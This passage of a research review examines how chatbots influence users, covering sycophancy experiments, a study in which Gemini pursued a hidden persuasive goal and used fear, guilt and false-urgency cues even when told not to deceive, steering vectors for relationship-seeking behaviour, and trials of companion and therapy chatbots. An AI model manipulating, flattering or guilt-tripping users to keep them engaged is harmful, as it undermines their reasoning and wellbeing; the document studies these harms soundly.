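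The experiments had no neutral group. Everyone received either approval or disapproval, so the difference between the groups could mean that approval made people more stubborn, that disapproval made them more contrite, or both. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. That is a reasonable explanation for leaving them out, but the size of the harm remains uncertain. If most of the effect came from disapproval, it would mainly show that a critical chatbot can prompt people to apologise, rather than that an approving one discourages them from doing so.

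It is also unclear who was right in the live chats. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper covering two of the three experiments, explains that the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants may therefore have had nothing to apologise for. The written disputes avoid this problem because outsiders had already judged them, but the participants had no personal stake in them. Together, the experiments give good evidence that approval changes how people see a quarrel, but less evidence that it made their judgement worse in any particular case.

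All the measurements were taken immediately after one exchange, so nobody knows how many people later apologised in real life. An angry phone call from a sister the next day might undo the chatbot's influence, or the user might return to the chatbot for more support.

For a therapy chatbot, the finding is most relevant to conversations about family and work. A rule against agreeing with users would not solve the problem, because a depressed patient who blames herself for everything may need to hear that she did nothing wrong.

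### Giving a model a hidden goal

The experiments on farewell lines and approving replies each tested one tactic. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a goal without specifying how to reach it. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India.

They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They classify deception as a kind of manipulation, and manipulation as a kind of persuasion. The definition draws on several of the philosophers discussed earlier, but unlike Klenk's and Sunstein's, it treats manipulation as always harmful to some degree, because even an unsuccessful attempt fails to respect the person's own deliberation.

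They could not observe this process harm directly, so they measured the model's propensity to manipulate, meaning the share of its replies that contained at least one of eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- hostility towards an outside group
- encouraging doubt about one's surroundings
- encouraging doubt about one's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

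Another language model counted the cues. The researchers had checked its accuracy against human judgements only for the policy conversations, so they did not count cues in those about finance or health.

The researchers assessed outcome harm by measuring efficacy, or how often people changed their beliefs or took some action after the conversation. Ethical rules prevented them from causing real damage, so they used small, mostly fictitious stakes. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a fictitious campaign group. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements, such as one that brought sleep quickly but might leave them groggy and another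 that was slower but safer. They could give up some of their bonus for a trial pack.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group read one-sided information cards. The other two talked with Gemini for at least five rounds while it argued for one side without disclosing its goal. For one of these groups, the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative cues. For the other, they did not tell it to use these cues, and they told it not to deceive people or make things up.

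### Manipulative cues and changed minds

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to use such cues, and 8.8% did when it had only the hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and hostility towards outsiders. If cues appeared independently, a user who received five replies from the model with only the hidden goal would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the real chance lower. The result matters for any company that gives a chatbot an aim, such as getting users to renew a subscription, and assumes it will use only honest arguments unless told otherwise.

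One version of the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other, but it was not noticeably more persuasive about policy. Both versions did better than the cards at strengthening people's existing views and at getting them to sign a petition, and the difference between the two was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on donations.

In finance, by contrast, the model strengthened people's views more often with manipulative instructions than without them, and both versions did so more often than the cards. Both versions also reversed people's views and got them to stake their bonus more often than the cards did, by similar margins.

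The model was least effective in health. When it had only a hidden goal, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference that people already held or to move those who had none. With manipulative instructions, it reversed people's preferences more often than the cards or the hidden-goal version did. Neither version had a detectable effect on whether people spent their bonus on the supplement or asked to speak to a health adviser. The cards may have been more persuasive in this domain because they carried invented reviews from other users, and people often rely on reviews when they buy such products.

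Manipulative cues may be more harmful than these results suggest. Some may persuade one person and put off another, so that the effects cancel out in the average. A frightening argument may also do process harm that a sound one does not, even if both change minds equally often.

The success of the conversations also doesn't show that manipulation was responsible, because the efficacy measures include minds changed by good arguments. A chatbot can answer objections and give more detail than a stack of cards, so an honest one might also have changed more minds than the cards did. Separating the effect of manipulation from that of honest conversation would require another group, in which the model openly stated its aim and used only fair arguments.

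Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants often responded alike. A company that tested a chatbot only on Americans would learn little about its effects on Indian users. The health results also need caution when applied to treatment, because choosing between two sleep supplements has little in common with telling a therapy chatbot about a fear or a bereavement.

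### Whether personal data makes messages more persuasive

Learning and therapy platforms hold much more information about their users than Gemini had about these participants, and critics fear that this information makes manipulation more powerful. Akbulut and colleagues describe the evidence on personalised persuasion as conflicting. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that AI-written messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than non-personalised ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that personalisation had only small effects. In their large experiments, the amount of factual information in a model's replies mattered more than personalisation or model size.

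Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of personalisation. One is fitting an appeal to someone's personality, so that an anxious person reads about safety and an adventurous one about excitement. Another is telling a model the person's age and voting record. The format probably matters too, because a chatbot can respond to what the user has just written even if it has no profile of her. Adding a profile may therefore improve a conversation less than it improves a fixed message, which otherwise reads the same for everyone.

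If models persuade mostly by providing information, that is partly reassuring. People who change their minds because of relevant facts are responding to reasons, provided that the facts are true and the model has not left out those that count against its position. But these experiments mainly concern opinions on public questions. A learning app designed to bring pupils back, or a companion app designed to keep users, has less need to change opinions. It can work through mood, habit and timing, where facts may matter much less.

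The other experiments suggest that a reply can have a strong effect with very little personal data. The most effective farewell line was the same for everyone who received it. Approval from a chatbot affected people in much the same way regardless of their age, personality or familiarity with AI. The chatbot could approve of a user's conduct in a quarrel based only on the account the user had just typed.

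A small average effect is also compatible with large effects on a few people, such as the vulnerable 2% in Williams and colleagues' simulation. If personal data made a harmful message 20 percentage points more likely to persuade 2% of users and made no difference to everyone else, the average effect would be 0.4 points, which most experiments would not detect. To measure the effect on vulnerable people, researchers would have to recruit enough of them and analyse their results separately, which raises ethical difficulties.

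Personal data may matter most after many conversations, when a chatbot can refer to a user's earlier worries or to what cheered her up last time. In a 15-minute experiment, it has almost no history to refer to. The four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues could examine this more directly because it compared chatbots with and without memory.

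## Trials lasting weeks: attachment, mood and dependence

A 15-minute experiment is too short for attachment to form. Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, asked British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. Of the 2,028 people who joined, 1,996 talked to it at least once and 1,820 reached the end. In a separate study, 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot in a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

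The researchers randomly varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship through humour, displays of feeling, claims of lived experience, talk about itself and signs of interest in the user. They also assigned participants to discuss either their own lives or British policy debates, and gave half of the participants a chatbot with notes on their earlier conversations.

### How a steering vector sets the dose

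The simplest way to make a chatbot friendly is to instruct it to be friendly, but a user can undo that by writing "act more like a tool". Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. Each layer of such a model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, and the next layer works from those lists. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add at one of the middle layers:

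new list = original list + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ is the dose. At zero the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is very friendly, and at −1, where the researchers subtract the vector, it is formal and distant. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

To find the vector, the researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with a friendly and a reserved answer to the same message. They adjusted its numbers until adding the vector made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the reserved ones more likely. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking at higher doses, and they stayed coherent. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model barely changed.

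The vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of doses. Some of the effects below may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with people more, and the trial can't separate these from the effects of friendliness.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that she no longer enjoys. To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked participants after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, for which participants rated every Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

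Most of the results compare the two positive doses, which the researchers call relationship-seeking, with the two negative ones, which they call relationship-avoiding. The negative doses make the chatbot deliberately cold, so the gap between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one would probably be smaller.

Over the month, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 7.4 points more engaging than cold ones, but no more helpful. This advantage shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from rising ratings for the cold chatbots, and the rest from falling ratings for the relationship-seeking ones. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would overestimate the lasting advantage almost threefold, which supports the researchers' worry about training on brief exchanges.

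Separation distress was 6.0 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots. It also rose at every dose, by about 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot altogether. This may show growing attachment, but a question about being sad that the conversations are finished means something different when there will be no more of them. The difference between doses is better evidence of attachment, because everyone faced the same ending.

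The table gives the other main differences in points.

| Measure (0–100) | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Personal topics minus politics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No clear difference |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | −4.3 |
| Felt understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
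| Expects to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Sees the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across the trial, and it fell faster at higher doses. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human relationships, in which excitement also fades but understanding usually grows.

Personal topics increased reliance more than friendliness did. The wording of the questions may explain part of this, because they asked whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice or wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions. Someone who talked about her insomnia is more likely to have advice to act on than someone who debated rail fares. However, the gap in reliance also grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, which the wording alone doesn't explain.

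The researchers also wanted a measure that did not depend on self-reported feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye. Of those who had used the chatbot for a month, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as in the single-session study, which implies a rate of roughly 28% there. Moderately friendly chatbots got the most goodbyes, but the coldest ones also got many, and the researchers detected no average difference between friendly and cold versions. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or pity for a program about to be switched off.

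### Moderate doses and memory

Engagingness, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a friendliness dose of around 0.5. At the full dose, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. The researchers compare this drop to the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause.

They also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, already slightly closer to the most effective dose than to zero. An auditor who looked only for extreme declarations of affection would miss the range in which people became most attached.

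Memory mattered much less, although people noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, people whose chatbot had memory gave an average of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those whose chatbot had none. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their health, and it moved their view of the chatbot towards "friend" by only 3 points. One reason may be that friendliness created an impression of memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did.

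This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots are so influential because they store personal data. But the test was mild, because the notes summarised short, scheduled conversations and nobody had trained the model to use them to keep people talking. A companion app that has learned which memories bring a lonely user back might have a larger effect.

### One extra person in 23

Average liking can fall and average distress can rise because of changes in different people, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot and separation distress had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but felt less separation distress. The remaining 23% liked it less but felt more separation distress, which the researchers call a dependency profile.

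They then calculated how many people would have to use a relationship-seeking chatbot, instead of a relationship-avoiding one, for one more person to show that profile. The formula is

number = 1 ÷ (share with a friendly chatbot − share with a cold one).

The answer was 23, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points (roughly 25% compared with 21%). It was 11, or about 9 percentage points, for people who discussed their own lives with a friendly chatbot compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

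This does not show that one user in 23 became dependent. About a fifth of the people with a cold chatbot also fitted the profile. The classification uses only the direction of each change, so it groups someone whose ratings barely moved with someone who grew miserable without the chatbot. It also includes the final-week rise in sadness. Nobody assessed whether these people had lost control of their use or were neglecting sleep, work or friends, and they could not have overused the trial's chatbot because the researchers set the schedule. The statistical evidence for the figure of 23 is also fairly weak (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test for an increase), though the combined result is stronger (p = 0.002).

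### Mood and health after a month

Relationship-seeking chatbots left people in a slightly better mood than cold ones, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. To look for lasting effects, the researchers combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (mostly depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and contact with other people). Friendliness had no detectable effect on either score. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm is very unlikely.

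After a month, people who had talked about their own lives had slightly worse emotional health than people who had talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the politics group was doing slightly better and the personal group about the same, so the difference does not show that personal conversations harmed people. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that personal conversations may have led people to miss a benefit they could have had elsewhere.

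That interpretation relies on comparing two studies, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. They came from the same pool, but people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may differ from people who sign up for one session. The comparison of goodbye rates has the same weakness. Everyone in both studies also used AI, so the trial provides no comparison between four weeks with a chatbot and four weeks without one.

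Some of the chatbot's influence worked through a false impression. A language model's claims of lived experience are untrue, and friendly versions made people 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious or have feelings. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief. Everyone in the trial knew they were talking to an AI.

### The trial of ChatGPT by text and voice

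*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, which was more expressive in tone and content. They also assigned each person to talk about anything, to follow a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or to follow a daily impersonal one, such as discussing how historical events shaped technology.

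The trial had four main outcomes. Participants reported loneliness on a questionnaire about feeling isolated, and socialising on a questionnaire about time with family and friends. Emotional dependence meant distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. Problematic use meant compulsive use that harmed other parts of a person's life.

The assigned version changed how long people used ChatGPT. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Comparing the two voices is fairer than comparing voice with text, because speaking and typing take different amounts of time. People used the engaging voice for about 11% longer than the neutral one.

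In the revised paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the four outcomes. In the March 2025 version, they had reported that the conditions affected people's wellbeing. For example, voice users appeared less lonely and less dependent than text users, and people given personal prompts appeared slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

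The revision is unsurprising because the earlier analysis compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, even though the version they were assigned had affected that time. Six minutes a day was fairly heavy use in the text group but typical in the engaging voice group. Matching people on minutes therefore meant comparing different kinds of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

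People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the month, reported more problematic use and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Daily use ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes. Heavy use may have caused these problems, but other events could also explain the correlation. For example, someone whose partner moves out in the second week will probably become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more. OpenAI, which published an analysis of its platform records alongside the trial, describes the links with heavy use as "not causal". Dependence was also low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

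Changing a chatbot's manner for a month made no detectable difference to loneliness in either the British or the American trial. A friendlier manner raised separation distress in the British trial, but the engaging voice had no significant effect on emotional dependence in the American trial, which used ChatGPT. Differences in design may explain why the results on attachment differed. Kirk and colleagues' British trial was twice as large, compared a friendly chatbot with an unnaturally cold one, and asked about ordinary sadness. Fang and colleagues compared versions that were all recognisably ChatGPT and used a scale meant to detect serious dependence, on which most people scored near the bottom.

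### Trials with a comparison group outside AI

Neither trial had a group that went without a chatbot, but a much larger French trial did. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) assigned people either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days or to carry on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and people in this group ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that those who talked to the AI also spent less time with friends and family, though they found the conversations pleasant.

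This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbots can increase loneliness. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the results point in the same direction across several outcomes. But a trial this size can detect an average difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically clear effect may still be small. The comparison also measures the effect of the whole assignment, not just the AI. Thinking about one's problems every day might lower a person's mood whether she types them to a chatbot or into a diary. Louis Fréget made a similar suggestion to Osmonbekov, saying that the conversations may prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to call a friend or go out. A diary group would help show how much of the effect comes from the AI.

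The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial there, in which first-year students spent two weeks messaging a chatbot called Sam, messaging another first-year student they didn't know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Sam's makers designed it to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Students who used it reported less negative mood than those who kept a journal, but only those who messaged another student became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so expressing empathy was not enough to reduce loneliness.

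Julian De Freitas, who led the research on farewell lines, raises two objections to this comparison in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The paired students had met briefly in person, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting seems the more serious problem, since memory mattered little in the British trial. A new student may also feel less lonely because she has met a potential friend on campus, which no chatbot could offer.

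*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or to word games, a comparison closer in kind to an app, for 21 days. It found no significant overall effect on their social lives, and the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the larger trials.

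Other studies found that chatbots reduced loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as one with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief returned each day during a week of use but did not build up. De Freitas also describes a six-week trial in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students without the app. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes another student trial in which one group followed a detailed plan of conversations with Replika and the other had access to counselling and health events. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported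 less loneliness.

Some of these results are compatible with the French ones. A conversation can cheer someone up for an hour and still replace a dinner with friends, but a questionnaire given immediately afterwards will measure only the change in mood. The six-week college trial is harder to reconcile with the French trial because it also compared a chatbot with no chatbot, and it lasted longer. The results may differ because a wellness app can encourage students to join a club or call home, while people in the French trial talked to whatever tool they chose. The participants' ages and the settings also differed. No trial has compared a purpose-built wellness companion with a general-purpose chatbot in the same population.

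Longer studies have observed people's own chatbot use instead of assigning it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not predict a later loss of connection. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users returned, and about a quarter of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted for dropout, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about why people left.

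### Attachment or addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call the bond that some users form. Psychologists have built at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance abuse. *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, a paper in *Addictive Behaviors*, objects to the word "addiction". It argues that intensive or habitual use should not be called an addiction without convincing evidence of impaired control and harmful consequences, and it compares the current concern to earlier panics about new technologies.

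*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that many scales of AI dependence were adapted from scales for social media or smartphones, and that they may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who feels lost when ChatGPT is down may need it for her job without being emotionally attached to it. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated 16 of 22 studies on such topics as weaker evidence and none above moderate. Yan chose and rated the studies alone, so another reviewer might have rated some of them differently. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, emotional dependence on AI has no official diagnosis, and some researchers treat it as an addiction while others treat it as a form of attachment.

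The trials don't show addiction in the average user. Kirk and colleagues observe that the strongest dose of an addictive drug does not usually put people off. They think their results are better described as displacement, in which people spend time on something that does them no good and neglect better things. Another hint comes from the Canadian trial, after which students who had messaged another student were the most likely to continue, and those who had used Sam were less likely to. None of this rules out addiction in a small number of people, whom trials of the general population are poorly suited to finding.

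De Freitas instead proposes attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. Attachment has four markers: people try to stay close to the attachment figure, are distressed by separation, turn to the figure for comfort, and feel confident enough to explore because they can return to the figure. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four. Replika users, for example, felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships, so the case is stronger for companion apps than for assistants.

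De Freitas concedes that evidence for the fourth marker is tentative, and the trials add little to it. If a chatbot gave people the confidence to go out and meet others, their social health should improve and they should eat dinner alone less often. But a friendlier chatbot did not improve social health in the British trial, and the French trial found more dinners alone. The studies of Replika users also leave out everyone who tried the app and felt nothing. The British trial avoids that problem and supports the second marker, separation distress. But its participants were paid to talk to a chatbot on a fixed schedule, so they had little chance to show whether they would turn to it when frightened.

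The choice between "addiction" and "attachment" affects what a company should change. An addiction is harmful by definition, but an attachment can be good for someone, and De Freitas does not want to prevent attachment to AI. He wants companies to keep features such as reliable availability and remove those that exploit the bond, such as a companion that acts hurt when the user leaves. In his view, this behaviour works on a separate motive, the urge to look after someone in distress, so a user who closes the app both gives up a source of comfort and abandons a character who seems to need her.

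The farewell experiments offer little support for this so far, since guilt did not help explain why people stayed. But De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on people who are already attached. Researchers could test this prediction by assigning people to a friendly or a cold chatbot for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did, and then having the chatbot plead with some of them to stay.

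## Trials of therapy chatbots: engagement and recovery

Warmer versions of companion-style and general-purpose chatbots left people's mental health much the same after a month. Makers of therapy chatbots have a better reason to pursue engagement, because patients can't benefit from exercises they never open. If more use means more benefit, people given a more engaging version of the same treatment should improve more.

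### The same exercises in an app and a workbook

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) recruited 540 American adults on Prolific who had raised anxiety or depression scores and were not in therapy. They randomly assigned 322 to Limbic Care, an app with a generative chatbot, and 218 to a digital workbook. Participants chose a cognitive behavioural course on worry, low mood or sleep, which was the same in both tools. The workbook presented the exercises as text, pictures and blank boxes, while the app's chatbot worked through them in conversation. The app also offered open-ended chat and "guided sessions", in which the chatbot asked about a problem and recommended an exercise for it. The researchers suggested that participants use their assigned tool four times a week, but paid them only for filling in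 surveys.

Over six weeks, people opened the app 9.6 times on average and the workbook 3.9 times. They spent 61 minutes on the app and 16 on the workbook. Use of both fell, to five minutes on the app and half a minute on the workbook in the last week.

Symptoms improved about equally. On the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21, scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook. On the PHQ-9 depression scale, which runs from 0 to 27, they fell by 2.7 points with both. Sleep and daily functioning also improved by similar amounts. The margins of error make it unlikely that the app was more than about a point better on either scale after six weeks.

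The extra use may have been too small to matter. It came to 45 minutes over six weeks, and people opened the app less than half as often as the researchers had suggested. The workbook group also started out about a point more anxious, which gave it more room to improve, and a tenth of that group printed the workbook, so the tracking software missed some of their reading. Even so, higher engagement figures are not in themselves a sign of better treatment, because an app can nearly quadruple the minutes people spend on therapy without a detectable improvement in their symptoms.

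The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either tool helped. People tend to join such studies when they feel bad, and many would feel better six weeks later anyway. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the falls were larger than those usually seen in people on waiting lists, but that compares different studies.

### Which kinds of use went with improvement

In both groups, people who spent longer on the materials improved faster. App users who completed more guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety and larger gains in daily functioning. The number of messages they sent in open-ended chat, the feature most like a companion app, did not predict improvement.

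These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests they ran. Users also chose how much to use each feature. Someone determined to get better may do more guided sessions and also go for more walks, and someone whose anxiety is easing may find the exercises easier to do. When the researchers compared the 94 people who had used guided sessions with 90 active workbook users, the guided-session users improved more in daily functioning but not in anxiety, depression or sleep. To find out whether guided sessions help, researchers would have to give some users an app without them.

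The safety results were good but limited. About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported a new health problem during the trial, none of them serious. Users rated 1,222 conversations and marked one as harmful, but a therapist reviewed it and considered it benign. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm. Users' ratings are also weak evidence of safety, since the simulated therapy users in Williams and colleagues' experiments rewarded harmful replies. The weekly question about "adverse physical or mental health events" would also probably miss a slowly growing reliance on the chatbot.

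The app did not seem to make people feel that they no longer needed a human therapist. By the end of the trial, people in both groups said they were more likely to see one, and the increase was about the same with the app as with the workbook.

Limbic, which makes the app, led the trial, and its therapists wrote the workbook, which is a reason for caution about the engagement and safety results. The finding on symptoms is more credible because the company would have preferred a different one. The researchers also made three changes to their plan. They dropped a comparison of the people who finished the study in each group, because the app and the workbook might have affected who finished. They measured minutes instead of completed exercises, which they couldn't track in the workbook. Finally, they had first designed the trial to show that the app was no worse than the workbook, and the same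 results might well have counted as a success by that standard.

### What the comparison group received

Most other trials report better results for chatbots, but they usually compare them with something weaker than a workbook of the same exercises.

Therabot is a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report a trial with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some got Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it during the first four. The rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions fell further with Therabot, after both four and eight weeks.

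A comparison with a waiting list can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of daily prompts, attention and the expectation of getting better. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review, calls for larger trials that compare such chatbots with an active alternative. Therabot also had help from staff, who intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that people reviewed all of Therabot's messages during the trial.

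The largest trial, reported by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Group therapy is a more demanding comparison than a waiting list. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, licensed psychologists led the group sessions, which lasted 90 minutes a week. Kai reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, but this result is less remarkable because group therapy worked less well than usual in this trial.

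It apparently had not. A second paper on the trial, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), gives the scores for 977 of the students. Average anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by 1.2 points in both other groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other groups getting worse. Students in group therapy ended up as anxious as those who got nothing, though they did better on depression. Kai may have protected students during a stressful period, which would be valuable, but the trial does not show that it outperforms an effective treatment for anxiety. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to the medical news site HCPLive, and a press release on EurekAlert! says a human support team backs up the chatbot at all hours.

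Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with an ordinary one. They enrolled 185 adults and analysed 147. One group was assigned nine sessions with ChatMind, a chatbot for solution-focused therapy, which helps people find a small next step instead of analysing the problem. A second group was assigned nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third only filled in surveys. After three weeks, depression scores had fallen by about two and a half points in both chatbot groups relative to the survey group, with no detectable difference between the chatbots. The groups were too small to rule out a modest advantage for either chatbot.

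Two trials of Woebot show how much the choice of comparison matters. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, gave 70 American students either the original scripted Woebot or an e-book about depression. Woebot reduced depression more. But the e-book mainly gave information about symptoms and treatments, while Woebot taught exercises, expressed sympathy and messaged students every day or two, and any of these differences could explain the result. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, assigned 160 adults to a scripted or a partly generative version of Woebot. This comparison isolates the effect of generative AI much better, but the researchers, all from the company that made Woebot, did not measure symptoms.

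| Chatbot and trial | Comparison | Engagement | Symptoms | Dropout or non-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limbic Care, 540 people, 6 weeks | Workbook with the same exercises | 61 minutes, against 16 | No detectable difference | 17% in each group missed the last survey |
| ChatMind, 147 people, 3 weeks | ChatGPT, or surveys only | 39% finished all sessions, against 62% with ChatGPT | Depression 2.7 points better than surveys only (ChatGPT 2.5); anxiety unclear | 35% to 40% missed the last survey |
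| Therabot, 210 people, 4 weeks plus 4 | Waiting list | 6.2 hours and 260 messages | Larger falls in all three conditions | 5% never used Therabot |
| Kai, 995 people, 12 weeks | Group therapy, or waiting list | Encouraged at least three times a week | Anxiety 2.2 points better than both; depression 2.0 better than waiting list | 36% missed the survey three months later |
| Generative Woebot, 160 people, 2 weeks | Scripted Woebot | 267 exchanges, against 342 | Not measured | 10% and 8% missing at the end |
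| Scripted Woebot (2017), 70 people, 2 weeks | E-book about depression | 12 conversations | Depression 2.5 points better; no difference in anxiety | 9%, against 31% with the e-book |

The dropout figures for ChatMind come from the text of the paper, but its table of participants gives higher figures. In the 2017 Woebot trial, the uneven dropout makes the main result less certain, because the researchers had to estimate final scores for nearly a third of the e-book group, and the students who left may have differed from those who stayed.

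Kuta and colleagues note that a change usually has to be about 3.3 points on the PHQ-9, or 3.7 on the GAD-7, to matter to patients. None of the differences in the table is that large. With an average of 2.5 points, some people could still have improved a great deal and others not at all.

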